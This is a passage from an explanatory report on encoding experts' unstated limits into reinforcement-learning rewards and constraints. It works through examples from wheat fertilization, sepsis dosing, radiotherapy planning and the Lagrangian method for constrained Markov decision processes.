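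Another thing the early rewards left out was the cost of finding out how the crop is doing. Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025), in *To Measure or Not*, had a system choose each week what to measure as well as how much nitrogen to apply to Dutch winter wheat. Their reward, in units worth roughly a kilogram of wheat, is

(grain growth) − 2 × (nitrogen applied) − 10 for each fertilizing trip − (cost of measurements)

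Measuring leaf area or soil moisture costs 5, measuring soil nitrogen or the crop's nitrogen uptake costs 20, and measuring the crop's total weight costs 25. The charge per trip is a small step towards accounting for labour. A separate rule caps nitrogen at 200 kilograms per hectare to reflect Dutch regulations.

When measurements were free, the system took each one about 20 to 27 times a year, including a decoy that returned random numbers. At realistic prices, it measured leaf area and soil moisture about five times each and almost never took the others, which Baja and colleagues consider agronomically sensible. The median yield was 7.86 tonnes per hectare with free measurements, 7.46 with realistic prices and 7.30 with a fixed schedule of three doses. The gain of 0.16 tonnes over the fixed schedule is small compared with the variation between years. At the study's prices, the measurements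 also cost about 77 kilograms of wheat a year, nearly half the gain.

All these results come from simulation. Tao and colleagues were planning field experiments in 2022, and Baja and colleagues still listed field trials as future work in 2025. Solow and colleagues warn that performance in their simulator may not carry over to the field. Baja and colleagues also assume no pests or diseases, no measurement error and no delay in getting results. The experiments show how a reward shapes a plan inside a crop model, but a farmer who tried to follow the plan might run into limits the model doesn't include.

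### Three rewards for treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Intensive care doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes. The best-known attempt to learn these doses by RL is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It learned from hospital records, and its reward depended only on whether the patient lived or died.

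Survival is an uncontroversial goal, but rewarding only survival gives the system one piece of feedback after days of decisions. It also leaves out the other harms doctors try to avoid, except where they affect survival. Later researchers mostly added feedback during treatment.

*A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the SOFA score in its reward. The score rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24 in total. Every four hours the reward is 0.6 times the fall in the score. At the end it is 24 if the patient survives for 90 days and −24 if not. Ignoring discounting, the four-hourly rewards add up to 0.6 times the fall from the first score to the last. A patient who goes from 8 to 6 adds 1.2, whether the score falls steadily or first rises to 11 for a day. Even a fall from 24 to 0 would add only 14.4, while survival makes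 a difference of 48. The four-hourly rewards may help the system learn faster, but they barely change its objective.

The "human expertise" in the title of Wu and colleagues' paper refers to treatments that doctors had recorded, not to advice about the reward. Training used these treatments in place of the algorithm's own choices when a patient's SOFA score was below 5. This lowered vasopressor doses in mild cases, and estimated survival rose from 97.5 to 97.8 percent, compared with 83.3 percent for the doctors' own decisions. Wu and colleagues estimated these rates from past records by converting the expected reward into a survival rate, so the evaluation can also miss a harm that the reward leaves out. They say that a reward covering only survival and SOFA is too narrow, and propose collecting expert advice to improve it. They also want future systems to consider side effects, cost and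 time in intensive care.

An earlier paper, *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* (Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018), uses a reward that the team's clinical colleagues recommended. At each step, the system receives a penalty equal to the estimated log odds of dying in hospital, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability of death. Because the penalty depends on the patient's current risk and not on the change since the last step, a day of worse health adds to the total penalty even if the patient later recovers. A system trained this way is discouraged from choosing treatments that make patients worse before they get better, whereas under Wu and colleagues' reward the temporary decline makes almost no difference to the total.

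Using the logarithm introduces a judgement that the clinicians may not have intended. Cutting a patient's risk of death from 2 to 1 percent lowers the penalty by about 0.7, and so does cutting it from 50 to 33 percent. The first change saves one patient in a hundred and the second saves about seventeen. A doctor who agreed that the system should reduce this risk might not value the two changes equally.

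Parbhoo and colleagues remark that there is little clinical literature on what to optimize in sepsis. HIV, the other disease in their paper, was easier because doctors already judge treatment by viral load and immune cell counts. Their HIV reward combines these measures with a penalty for mutations, and puts the most weight on viral load because it tends to show earlier that treatment is failing.

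Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, drew on published clinical criteria instead of personal advice. They defined seven rewards from changes in six measures: the SOFA score, a shorter version of it, blood pressure, lactate (which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen), blood oxygen and clotting time. The first four come from the international definition of sepsis and septic shock. A decision-tree method identified the last two as the strongest influences on death. Their method estimates the weights from treatment records, so they wrote only the list of rewards by hand.

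The form of those terms still matters. The blood pressure term rewards any rise, so going from 65 to 75 millimetres of mercury counts as much as going from 55 to 65, even though the guideline that Wu and colleagues cite sets an initial target of 65. Vasopressors raise blood pressure, so the term can reward giving more of them after the patient has reached the target. The terms for lactate and clotting time increase as the patient gets worse, so the reward makes sense only if their estimated weights are negative.

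Adding up the changes creates another problem, because Yu and Huang first pass each one through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Ten separate one-point improvements in SOFA then add about 7.6 times the weight to the reward, while a sudden ten-point relapse subtracts only 1 times the weight. A patient who recovers slowly and relapses all at once is back where they started, but the total reward is positive. No treatment could put a patient through this cycle at will, but the total can clearly fail to reflect the patient's condition.

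The results of these studies can't show how much the choice of reward alone changes treatment, because the studies also differ in their patients, available actions and algorithms. The formulas do show that each reward favours different treatments, and that even when clinicians approve what goes into a reward, much of the choice is left to whoever writes the formula.

### Judging each step in isolation

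An experiment suggests that even RL specialists often get the reward function wrong. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with RL training an hour to write a reward function for a very simple world, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Most were doctoral students, and the rest were a postdoctoral researcher, master's students and advanced undergraduates. At each step, a simulated animal has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The aim is to minimise how many of 200 steps it spends hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

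When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 participants' rewards led to the right behaviour. In the hardest layouts, with the two in opposite corners, only 14 did. For the other 16 (53 percent), the best policy under the reward was not the one the participant wanted.

This happened mainly because participants scored each situation by how good it looked. Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent reasoned this way, while only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, and 1 for being neither. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water forever.

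A rough calculation shows why. In the participant's grid, the food can be nine steps from the water. Suppose the animal makes the trip without getting thirsty, eats for about ten steps until thirst sets in, and walks back. It earns 9 × 0.3 on the way out and about 10 at the food, then loses 9 on the way back, for a total of about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 a step. Staying at the water earns about 0.3 a step, so the trip isn't worth making and the participant's reward fails in this hard layout. In an easier layout, with the food only three steps away, the trip earns about 0.5 a step, so it is worth making and the reward looks right.

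An agronomist could easily make the same mistake if asked to score the crop each week. Each score could be sincere, yet their sum would not reflect what the agronomist wants. For example, they might give a thick green canopy high scores in April because it looks healthy then. An optimizer that maximizes the total could then apply extra nitrogen to keep the canopy thick, even if this made the crop fall over in summer, because the points gained in spring might outweigh those lost later.

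Participants also tended to fit their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had already tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate test of 5,196 rewards, Booth and colleagues found that the ranking of rewards under one discount factor (which sets how much later rewards count) barely predicted the ranking under another. A reward that keeps a system within an expert's limit in testing may therefore stop doing so when an engineer changes a seemingly unrelated setting. The study covers only one artificial task, but a favourable one, because participants knew exactly what counted as success and had only four numbers to choose.

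### Goals and rewards from non-specialists

If RL specialists struggle to write reward functions, people could instead state a goal without numbers. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with members of the public, most of whom had never taken an AI course. In the main specification study, 15 people watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal, which listed facts that should be true at the end, and a reward, which was a table of scores for taking an action while a fact was true. Rani and colleagues then checked whether each goal and each reward would produce the behaviour in the video.

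Only 8 of the 45 goals were correct, compared with 21 of the 45 rewards. People often listed facts that were true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later puts it down. When new videos showed which facts had stopped being true, five more participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. In a third version, which gave scores for facts alone, people got 10 of 15 right with both. Participants still preferred goals. In the main study, 87 percent found them easier, and writing rewards took about 80 percent longer.

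The mistake with the suitcase is relevant here because many of experts' constraints concern how a result is reached. Rani and colleagues point out that a planner given only a goal takes the shortest route to it, so no goal can specify a detour. A farmer who wants the tractor to go round a wet patch can't express that by describing the finished field, but a reward function can include a penalty for crossing the patch.

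The results are less encouraging for tacit constraints than they look, because the participants could see the desired behaviour and only had to translate it into numbers. An expert writing a reward must first notice which limits matter. The participants also worked in a simple world, with six or seven facts and no chance events. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say they may not hold in more complex settings.

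### Scoring a reward against an expert's rankings

A reward's author can catch some of these errors before training by checking the totals against an expert's judgement of whole plans. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, from start to finish. The expert looks at pairs of trajectories and says which is better, and a program checks which of each pair has the higher total reward. If the two agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, the score is

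(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where X counts the pairs that only the reward rates as equal, and Y those that only the expert does. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In a study with 11 people and the same food-and-water world, having the score raised the rate at which they picked a reward that worked by 41 percent, and 82 percent preferred to have it.

Choosing between finished reward functions is easier than writing one, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 RL practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a craft must land between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, the expert's preference for each pair, and the total reward that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the score, which changed whenever they adjusted a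 weight.

Systems trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad 63 percent of the time on average, against 20 percent for the other five (one-sided p = 0.042). People who had the score also reported a 30 percent lower workload. The samples are tiny, though. For the group of five, the reported standard error was also 20 percentage points, which implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never. The "domain expert" was one of the researchers, and the participants received a list of features that the researchers assumed was sufficient. The process was still slow, averaging 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without, so Muslimani and colleagues developed a way to learn the reward directly from the expert's comparisons.

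In the wheat field example, such a score can detect a weakness in a reward function that looking at the resulting plan would miss. Suppose the agronomist compares plans with 100, 125, 150, 175 and 200 kilograms of nitrogen. They like 150 best, then 125 and 100, and put 175 and 200 last because the crop might fall over. The profit formula orders four of the ten pairs as the agronomist does, orders five the opposite way and ties one, for a score of about −0.11. Adding a penalty of 1 for each kilogram above 150 raises the score to 0.4, and a penalty of 5 raises it to 1. Both penalties lead to the same plan at current prices, but only the penalty of 5 would still work if the price of grain doubled.

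It can do so only because the comparisons include plans that break the limit. If the agronomist had seen only the plans with 100, 125 and 150 kilograms, the original profit formula would have scored a perfect 1.

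## What can be learned by asking experts to compare options?

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses an expert's comparisons to check a reward function that someone has already written. An engineer can also work out the reward function from the comparisons. This is called preference elicitation, or learning what someone values from their choices or rankings among options. The expert only has to say which of two plans is better, so the method might pick up limits that the expert follows but can't state.

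### From choices to a penalty

The engineer first describes each option by its attributes, the measurable features that might matter to the expert. For the wheat field, these could be the profit and the number of kilograms of nitrogen above 150. The engineer then writes a formula with unknown weights that combines the attributes into a single score, the utility. Here it could be

utility = profit − w × (kilograms above 150)

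The agronomist chooses between pairs of plans, and each choice narrows down w. The plan with 150 kilograms has a utility of 1400, and the plan with 175 has 1412.5 − 25w. If the agronomist prefers 150, w is at least 0.5. Preferring 150 to 160, which earns a profit of 1408, raises that bound to 0.8. Alternatives closer to 150 give higher bounds, but the bound never passes 1, because an extra kilogram at 150 adds only about 1 to profit. At these prices, choices between 150 and a higher rate can't distinguish a penalty of 1 from a penalty of 100 or an absolute ban.

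The engineer can learn more by making the permitted plan less profitable. A plan with 140 kilograms earns 1388, so preferring it to 160 shows that w is at least 2. A plan with 100 earns 1300, so preferring it to 151 would show that w is at least about 101. Every choice that respects the limit gives only a lower bound on w, so no number of them can prove that the limit is absolute. A single choice that breaks it, such as preferring 151 kilograms to 100, proves that the agronomist would exceed the limit for enough profit. Many agronomists probably would, since the risk of lodging rises gradually.

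People also make mistakes and change their minds, so engineers usually fit the weights with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that the expert prefers plan A to plan B as

1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)) / β))

where U is the utility and β sets how erratic the expert is. Two plans with equal utility each have a 50 percent chance. When β is close to zero, the expert almost always picks the plan with the higher utility. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the expert's recorded answers most probable.

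Suppose β is 5 and the agronomist compares 150 with 160 kilograms for ten similar fields. If they choose 150 for seven, the best-fitting w is about 1.2. If they choose 150 for all ten, no value of w fits best, because raising w always makes the answers slightly more probable. The engineer then has to cap w or assume which values are plausible, and that choice largely determines the size of the penalty.

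### Choosing the next question

Because an expert's time is scarce, a program can choose each question based on the answers so far, a method called active querying. Suppose the agronomist has preferred 150 to 160 and the engineer is confident that w is no more than 3.2, which leaves a range of 0.8 to 3.2. Comparing 140 with 160 splits that range at 2, so either answer halves it. Comparing 150 with 175 would add nothing, because the earlier answer already implies the result. When answers are unreliable, the program estimates how much each possible question would reduce uncertainty about w on average, and asks the one with the largest expected reduction.

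Another approach is to ask only questions that could change the plan. The regret of a plan is how far its utility falls short of the best plan's under the expert's true weights. Because those weights are unknown, the program calculates the highest regret possible within the remaining range. In the example, regret for 150 kilograms is highest when w is 0.8, where the best rate would be 155 and the regret 0.5 per hectare. No further question about w could improve the plan by more than that, so a program that minimizes worst-case regret would probably stop, while one that minimizes uncertainty about w would keep asking.

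Stopping early saves the agronomist's time, but the right stopping point depends on prices. If the price of grain doubled, the worst-case regret of staying at 150 would rise to about 30, and the question about 140 and 160 would then be worth asking. An engineer who stops early should therefore keep the range of w along with the recommended plan.

Neither approach can find an attribute that the engineer left out. If the agronomist rejects a plan for an unlisted reason, such as wet soil, the program will explain the rejection with whichever listed attribute happens to fit.

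### Learning to judge flight

This method seems well suited to fast-jet flying, because experts recognize good handling but can't always explain it. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) points out that an expert needs only tacit knowledge to choose between two flights. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) tested the idea in simulations of following another aircraft, chasing one and approaching a runway. They used hand-written scoring formulas in place of pilots, whose comparisons would have been costly to collect. In the main experiments, the flight with the higher score always won the comparison.

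After each simulated flight, the program compared it with earlier ones, updated the learned reward and used it to plan the next flight. It made at most 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights. The reward was a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the altitude is below 50, with a number at the end of each branch. An engineer can read such a tree and see which limits it contains.

In the chasing task, the formula favoured staying 20 units from the other aircraft and heavily penalized dropping below an altitude of 50. The best tree included the altitude limit, and a jet using it broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. The program could learn the limit because four of the training flights had broken it. In all 49 comparisons between those flights and ones at a safe altitude and similar distance, the formula ranked the safe flight higher. But the tree didn't include the ideal distance of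 20, and the smallest distance in any of its conditions was 43.3. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the comparisons may not have covered that distinction well enough, and that active querying might help.

The method's performance held up until about 20 percent of the answers were wrong, and results were nearly as good with only a quarter of the comparisons. But the test was easier than real life in one respect. Engineers had chosen 30 features to describe each flight, including everything the formulas used, whereas a real pilot might judge a flight by something that isn't on the list. Bewley and colleagues left tests with real experts to future work.

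### How radiotherapy planners set trade-offs

Radiotherapy researchers work with real specialists' judgements. The treatment has to give a tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs around it, and these goals conflict. *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* (Jafar and Jia, 2025) describes the usual process. A physician prescribes a dose for the tumour and tolerable doses for nearby organs. A planner turns the prescription into an objective, and software searches for the machine settings that score best. The planner inspects the result, changes the objective and tries again, often for hours. The physician may then ask for further changes. Jafar and Jia note that personal preference can lead a physician to reject a plan that meets the standard guidelines, so the written limits don't include everything the physician cares about.

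The objective is usually a weighted sum of penalties, one for each goal. Planners set the weights by trial and error, and the effect of changing one is not always intuitive (Szalkowski, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Automatic Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy*). Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2019) automated the adjustments in *Prescription Value-Based Automatic Optimization of Importance Factors in Inverse Planning*. If an organ's maximum dose is 10 percent too high, their program adds 1.1 to that goal's weight, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Goals that are met get smaller additions. If the plan is still unacceptable, the program multiplies the additions for the unmet goal. Across ten prostate patients, with one common type of objective, the multiplier for the tumour goals ranged from 1 to 10. Weights that suit one patient may therefore suit another badly, even if the physician's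 priorities are the same.

Newer systems use AI to make this adjustment. In *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning in Head-and-Neck Cancer Proton Therapy* (2025), an RL system chooses among 22 adjustments to the planning priorities. Its reward is a hand-written 150-point score based on published criteria and one institution's guidelines. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a language model that takes general instructions from the user, who is in effect making comparisons in words. The model searches the patient's earlier plans for one closer to the trade-off the user wants and uses it as a reference for changing the objectives.

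Planners can avoid weights by ranking the goals in a "wish-list". The software satisfies the first goal as far as it can, fixes that result as a constraint, and moves on to the next. Guo and colleagues' program applies a simple ranking of this kind when it evaluates a plan, requiring at least 95 percent of the target to receive the minimum dose before it tries to improve the organ doses. *RadOncGym* (2026), a test environment in which an AI agent chooses the weights, likewise instructs the agent to preserve target coverage before seeking optional reductions in organ dose. A ranking is easier to state than a set of weights, but a strict one rules out some sensible trade-offs. A physician might accept slightly less target coverage in return for a much lower dose to the bladder, but software that follows a strict ranking would never produce that plan.

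A physician can find such exchanges by looking through Pareto-optimal plans, meaning plans that no other plan improves on for one goal without doing worse on another. Software can calculate a sample of these plans, 24 to 30 per patient in Szalkowski and colleagues' study, and let the user move between them. Many Pareto-optimal plans would be clinically unacceptable, so Szalkowski and colleagues narrowed the search with dose limits predicted from earlier patients' plans. In *Demo* (2025), the user moves sliders instead. Setting them to favour organs over an even dose to the target lowered the predicted maximum dose to the spinal cord from 38.3 to 34.2 gray, although the average doses to the lips and mouth rose slightly.

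*ALMo* (Chen, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of exploration with limits that clinicians state outright. The system plans brachytherapy for cervical cancer, in which doctors place radiation sources inside or next to the tumour. The clinician sets an aim and a limit for each goal. For the bladder, one guideline gives an aim of 513 centigray and a limit of 601. The utility is 1 at the aim, 0 at the limit and minus infinity beyond it, so a dose of 557, halfway between the two, scores 0.5. Doses better than the aim score a little more, up to a ceiling. Because the clinician states the limit, the system doesn't have to infer from choices whether it is absolute.

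The clinician's weighting of the goals remains unknown, so the system offers a small set of plans. For every possible weighting, it computes the ratio of the value of the best plan in the set to that of the best plan overall, and it picks the set whose lowest ratio is highest. This is close to minimizing worst-case regret. In a test on 25 past cases, 65 percent of the plans had better dose figures than the manual ones. Planning took about 17 minutes on average, compared with at least 30 by the usual method.

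### Predicting what a physician will approve

Researchers have also tried to learn physicians' preferences from their approvals, which takes none of the physicians' time if the records already exist. But clinics usually keep only the approved plans. Gao, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting treatment plan approval probability for high-dose-rate brachytherapy of cervical cancer*, had 248 approved plans from 63 patients and no rejected ones. They made artificial rejections by worsening the doses in approved plans, and trained a model to distinguish these from the approved plans.

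On new patients, when the artificial rejections differed from the approved plans by 20 percent, the model had a 74 percent chance of scoring an approved plan above a rejected one. When they differed by 5 percent, the chance fell to 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The task is hard partly because approvals are inconsistent. Among patients with similar anatomy and the same prescription, the doses in approved plans differed by about 10 percent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a rejected plan can also be a good one that nobody had time to develop.

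Gao and colleagues intend to use the predicted approval as the reward for an automatic planner. Lower doses to healthy organs are better, but the model's predicted approval didn't always reflect this. It stayed fairly high when these doses fell slightly but dropped when they fell a long way, because the training data contained few such plans and the method treated unfamiliar plans as rejected. A planner given this reward could therefore choose a higher organ dose than necessary. Gao and colleagues suggest adding artificial approved plans with lower organ doses. That would fix this known error, but other errors might still affect the planner's choices.

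Fiandra, Cattani and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Predicting Clinician Evaluation of Treatment Plans*, avoided artificial rejections by having a senior oncologist judge 240 breast cancer plans. Each of 120 past patients had one manual plan and one automatic plan, and the oncologist didn't know which were which. The best models predicted the judgements with about 87 percent accuracy, compared with about 71 percent for predicting approval every time.

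The oncologist considered all 240 plans clinically acceptable, but approved only 92 of the 120 manual plans without asking for further work. One possible reason is that asking for more work in a clinic takes up staff time and may delay treatment, while asking in a study does neither. If so, a model trained on the study's answers might be stricter than the same oncologist would be on a busy day.

### When the choice decides the treatment

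A study at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto tested whether oncologists choose differently when a patient's treatment depends on their choice. UHN (2021), the hospital network that runs the centre, reports that an algorithm learned from the treatment plans of 99 past prostate cancer patients. For each new patient, it found the most similar past patients and inferred a treatment from theirs. Oncologists then compared its plan with one made by a human specialist, without knowing which was which. They chose the algorithm's plan 83 percent of the time for patients whose treatment was already over, but 61 percent of the time for patients who were about to receive the chosen plan.

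*AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021) reports 50 patients in each group. If each patient counts as one independent choice, a 95 percent confidence interval for the drop of 22 percentage points runs from about 5 to 39 points. The drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

A reward fitted to the simulated choices would make the machine's advantage about three and a half times as large as a reward fitted to the real choices would. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β set to 1, the simulated choice rate of 83 percent means that the machine's plans lead by about 1.6 units of utility, while the real rate of 61 percent means a lead of only about 0.45.

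The most direct explanation is that responsibility changed the oncologists' judgement. Tom Purdie, one of the researchers, suggested that doctors may judge differently when they feel a patient's care is at stake. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer*, a review, similarly concludes that simulated tests may not predict what doctors will accept in practice, even when experts judge the plans without knowing where they came from. An oncologist who is about to treat someone may notice a risk that they would overlook in an exercise. If so, comparisons that don't affect a patient's treatment would miss some of the most important unwritten constraints.

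Purdie gave Borfitz another explanation, which was that when the two plans were of similar quality, the doctors went back to the kind they had used before. The doctors' real choices alone can't show whether this was mere habit or sensible caution, since the doctors have seen how patients fare with familiar plans. If it was habit, a reward learned from those choices would treat the habit as a constraint.

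Differences between the two groups could also explain the drop, even if consequences had no effect. The groups were similar but contained different patients, and the human plans may have been better in the second group. The mix of oncologists could also have contributed, because oncologists can disagree widely. In Nemoto, Saito and colleagues' *Evaluation of deep learning-based automated radiotherapy planning for early-stage lung cancer* (2025), one oncologist preferred the automatic plan in 62.5 percent of cases with tumours in the outer lung, and another in 37.5 percent of the same cases. That gap is larger than the drop in Toronto, although it comes from only eight patients.

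Simple distrust of machines is a less likely explanation, because the oncologists didn't know which plans came from the algorithm, though they may sometimes have guessed correctly. In *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning*, a later study of brain tumours at the same centre, Tsang, Tsui and colleagues (2024) asked oncologists to identify the machine's plan. They were right about half the time, compared with about a third expected by chance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

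That study also involved real treatment decisions. Machine plans made up 34.5 percent of the plans shown and 36.1 percent of those chosen, so the oncologists showed no sign of avoiding them. But Tsang and colleagues didn't include simulated choices, so we can't tell from their results whether the oncologists would have chosen machine plans more often in an exercise.

A stronger test would have the same oncologists judge the same pairs of plans twice, once as an exercise and once to decide treatment, far enough apart that they forget their first answers. For the wheat field, an engineer could ask the agronomist to choose between nitrogen rates on a screen, and later between the same rates for strips of a field the agronomist manages. Where the choices differ, the engineer could ask what worried the agronomist about the rate they rejected for the field. Concern about lodging would suggest a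 constraint, while "we've always done it this way" would at least be a reason to test the other rate on a small strip.

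## How is a stated limit imposed on a learning system?

Suppose the agronomist has now stated the limit of 150 kilograms and doesn't want extra profit to count as a reason for breaking it. An engineer can write this down as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an RL problem by its situations, its actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and the reward at each step. The constrained version adds one or more costs, which the system measures separately from the reward, and sets a limit on each. With one cost, the task is to find the policy π that will

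maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. For the wheat field, the reward is profit, the cost is the nitrogen applied and d is 150.

### A price that rises until the limit holds

A common way to solve such problems is the Lagrangian method, which charges the system for the cost at an adjustable price, the multiplier λ. In the wheat field, the system then maximizes

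800 + 7N − 0.02N² − λ × (N − 150)

For any given λ, the best rate is 175 − 25λ. After each round the program updates the multiplier to

λ + η × (N − 150), or to zero if that is negative

where η is a step size. The multiplier therefore rises while the system breaks the limit and falls while the system has room to spare. Start with λ at 0 and η at 0.02. The system picks 175, which is 25 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.5. It then picks 162.5, and λ rises to 0.75. Each round halves the remaining excess, and λ settles at 1, where the best rate is exactly 150. In a real RL problem nobody has a formula for the best action, so training adjusts the policy and the multiplier together in small steps.

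The final multiplier is worth showing to the agronomist. A value of 1 means that raising the limit by one kilogram would earn about one more unit of currency per hectare. The agronomist might want to reconsider the limit if the value were 50. A value of 0 would mean that the limit makes no difference.

The table compares the constraint with fixed penalties on each kilogram above 150, at different prices.

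| Grain price | Nitrogen price | Rate with no limit | Rate with penalty of 0.5 | Rate with penalty of 1 | Rate with constraint | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 175 | 162.5 | 150 | 150 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 183 | 175 | 167 | 150 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 187.5 | 181 | 175 | 150 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

A penalty of 1 is just enough at the original prices, but when the grain price rises to 0.30, the system goes up to about 167 kilograms. With the constraint, it stays at 150 because the multiplier rises to 2. The multiplier normally stops changing when training ends, so the engineer has to retrain the system after the price change, but can keep the same limit, whereas a penalty would need a new value.

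### Why not just use a large penalty?

A penalty of 5 per excess kilogram would hold the rate at 150 in every row of the table. That would be a good solution for a problem with one variable and a known formula. Large penalties cause more trouble when a system learns by trial and error, because it can learn to avoid them instead of doing the task.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how hard it is to find penalties that work in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated character to cross a video-game arena while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying out of lava 99 percent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 percent of the time. For each requirement, they tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. When the marker was the only requirement, every weight produced a character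 that met it. With lava added, 2 of the 49 combinations of weights met both requirements and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations met them all and did the task well.

Roy and colleagues then replaced the weights with limits. Each limit applies to an indicator that is 1 when the character does the unwanted thing and 0 otherwise, so the indicator's average is the share of time the character spends doing it. A designer can write "in lava at most 1 percent of the time" and use that number directly as the limit. Experts can probably say how often a behavior is acceptable more easily than how many points to deduct for it.

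When Roy and colleagues imposed one limit at a time, the constrained system did the task and kept to the limit. With five at once, it met them all but failed completely at the task, because it had settled on a trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without violating a limit. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a constraint that the character reach its goal in 99 percent of attempts, and they used that constraint's multiplier to strengthen the main reward. Someone who collects dozens of limits from an agronomist might need a similar correction, or the system may learn to satisfy them by doing nothing.

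Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties for any non-negotiable requirement. In one test, a classification task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target, although they say a finer search might have found one that did. The Lagrangian method hit it with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid.

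Another argument for constraints is that they make people more accountable. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes a requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas changing a limit from 150 to 160 is a visible decision that the agronomist can object to.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences and quantities with no clear threshold. The nitrogen limit is a borderline case by that test, because the risk of lodging rises gradually. A penalty that matched the true risk at every rate would be better than a fixed ceiling. But an agronomist who can't say how much risk each kilogram adds may still be able to give a limit of 150, which is the only number the constraint requires.

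The Lagrangian method can also fail to settle. If η is 0.08 in the wheat example, λ jumps between 0 and 2, and the rate swings between 175 and 125 forever. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of instability a widely recognized problem even with a single multiplier. Engineers can damp the swings, but they then have to choose settings for the damping.

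A limit that no policy can meet causes a different failure. When Roy and colleagues required their character never to touch the ground, the multiplier kept growing until the character's performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers to always add up to a fixed total prevented the collapse. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that keeps growing is a useful warning, because it often means the system cannot satisfy the constraint. An engineer who sees this could ask the expert whether two of the limits conflict.

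### "Never", "rarely" and "on average"

The constraint J_C ≤ d applies to an average, so individual outcomes can still exceed d. Suppose a contractor offers only three fertilizer programmes, of 100, 150 and 200 kilograms, with made-up profits of 1300, 1340 and 1400. If nitrogen must average at most 150 over many seasons, the best policy is to choose between 100 and 200 by coin toss each year. That earns 1350 on average, 10 more than applying 150 every year, but it breaks the agronomist's limit in half of all seasons. An algorithm that finds this policy is working correctly. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy for a constrained problem may have to be random, which is never necessary in an unconstrained one.

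The engineer therefore has to find out which kind of limit the expert means. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines seven common forms. The table shows the main ones, along with two alternatives, a fixed penalty and a blocked action. The farming examples are not from the survey.

| Form | What it guarantees if the system satisfies it | Where it fits |
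|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Nothing, since a large enough gain outweighs it | Preferences, such as fewer trips with the spreader |
| Average total cost | The average over many runs stays within the limit, but single runs may exceed it | Budgets, such as nitrate leaching over many years |
| Average cost at each step | The average holds separately at every step, but single cases may exceed it | Limits that change during the season |
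| Chance of any violation | At most a stated share of runs contain a violation | "Rarely", such as lodging in one season out of 20 |
| Certain limit at each step | No step ever breaks the limit | "Never", such as spraying in a strong wind |
| Blocked action | The system cannot carry out the listed actions | "Never", when the action alone breaks the limit |

If an expert says a limit can "rarely" be broken, a follow-up question is needed about the time period, because breaking it in 5 percent of weeks differs from breaking it in 5 percent of seasons. If a system makes one decision a week over a 20-week season, and each decision has an independent 5 percent chance of breaking the limit, about 64 percent of seasons will contain at least one violation.

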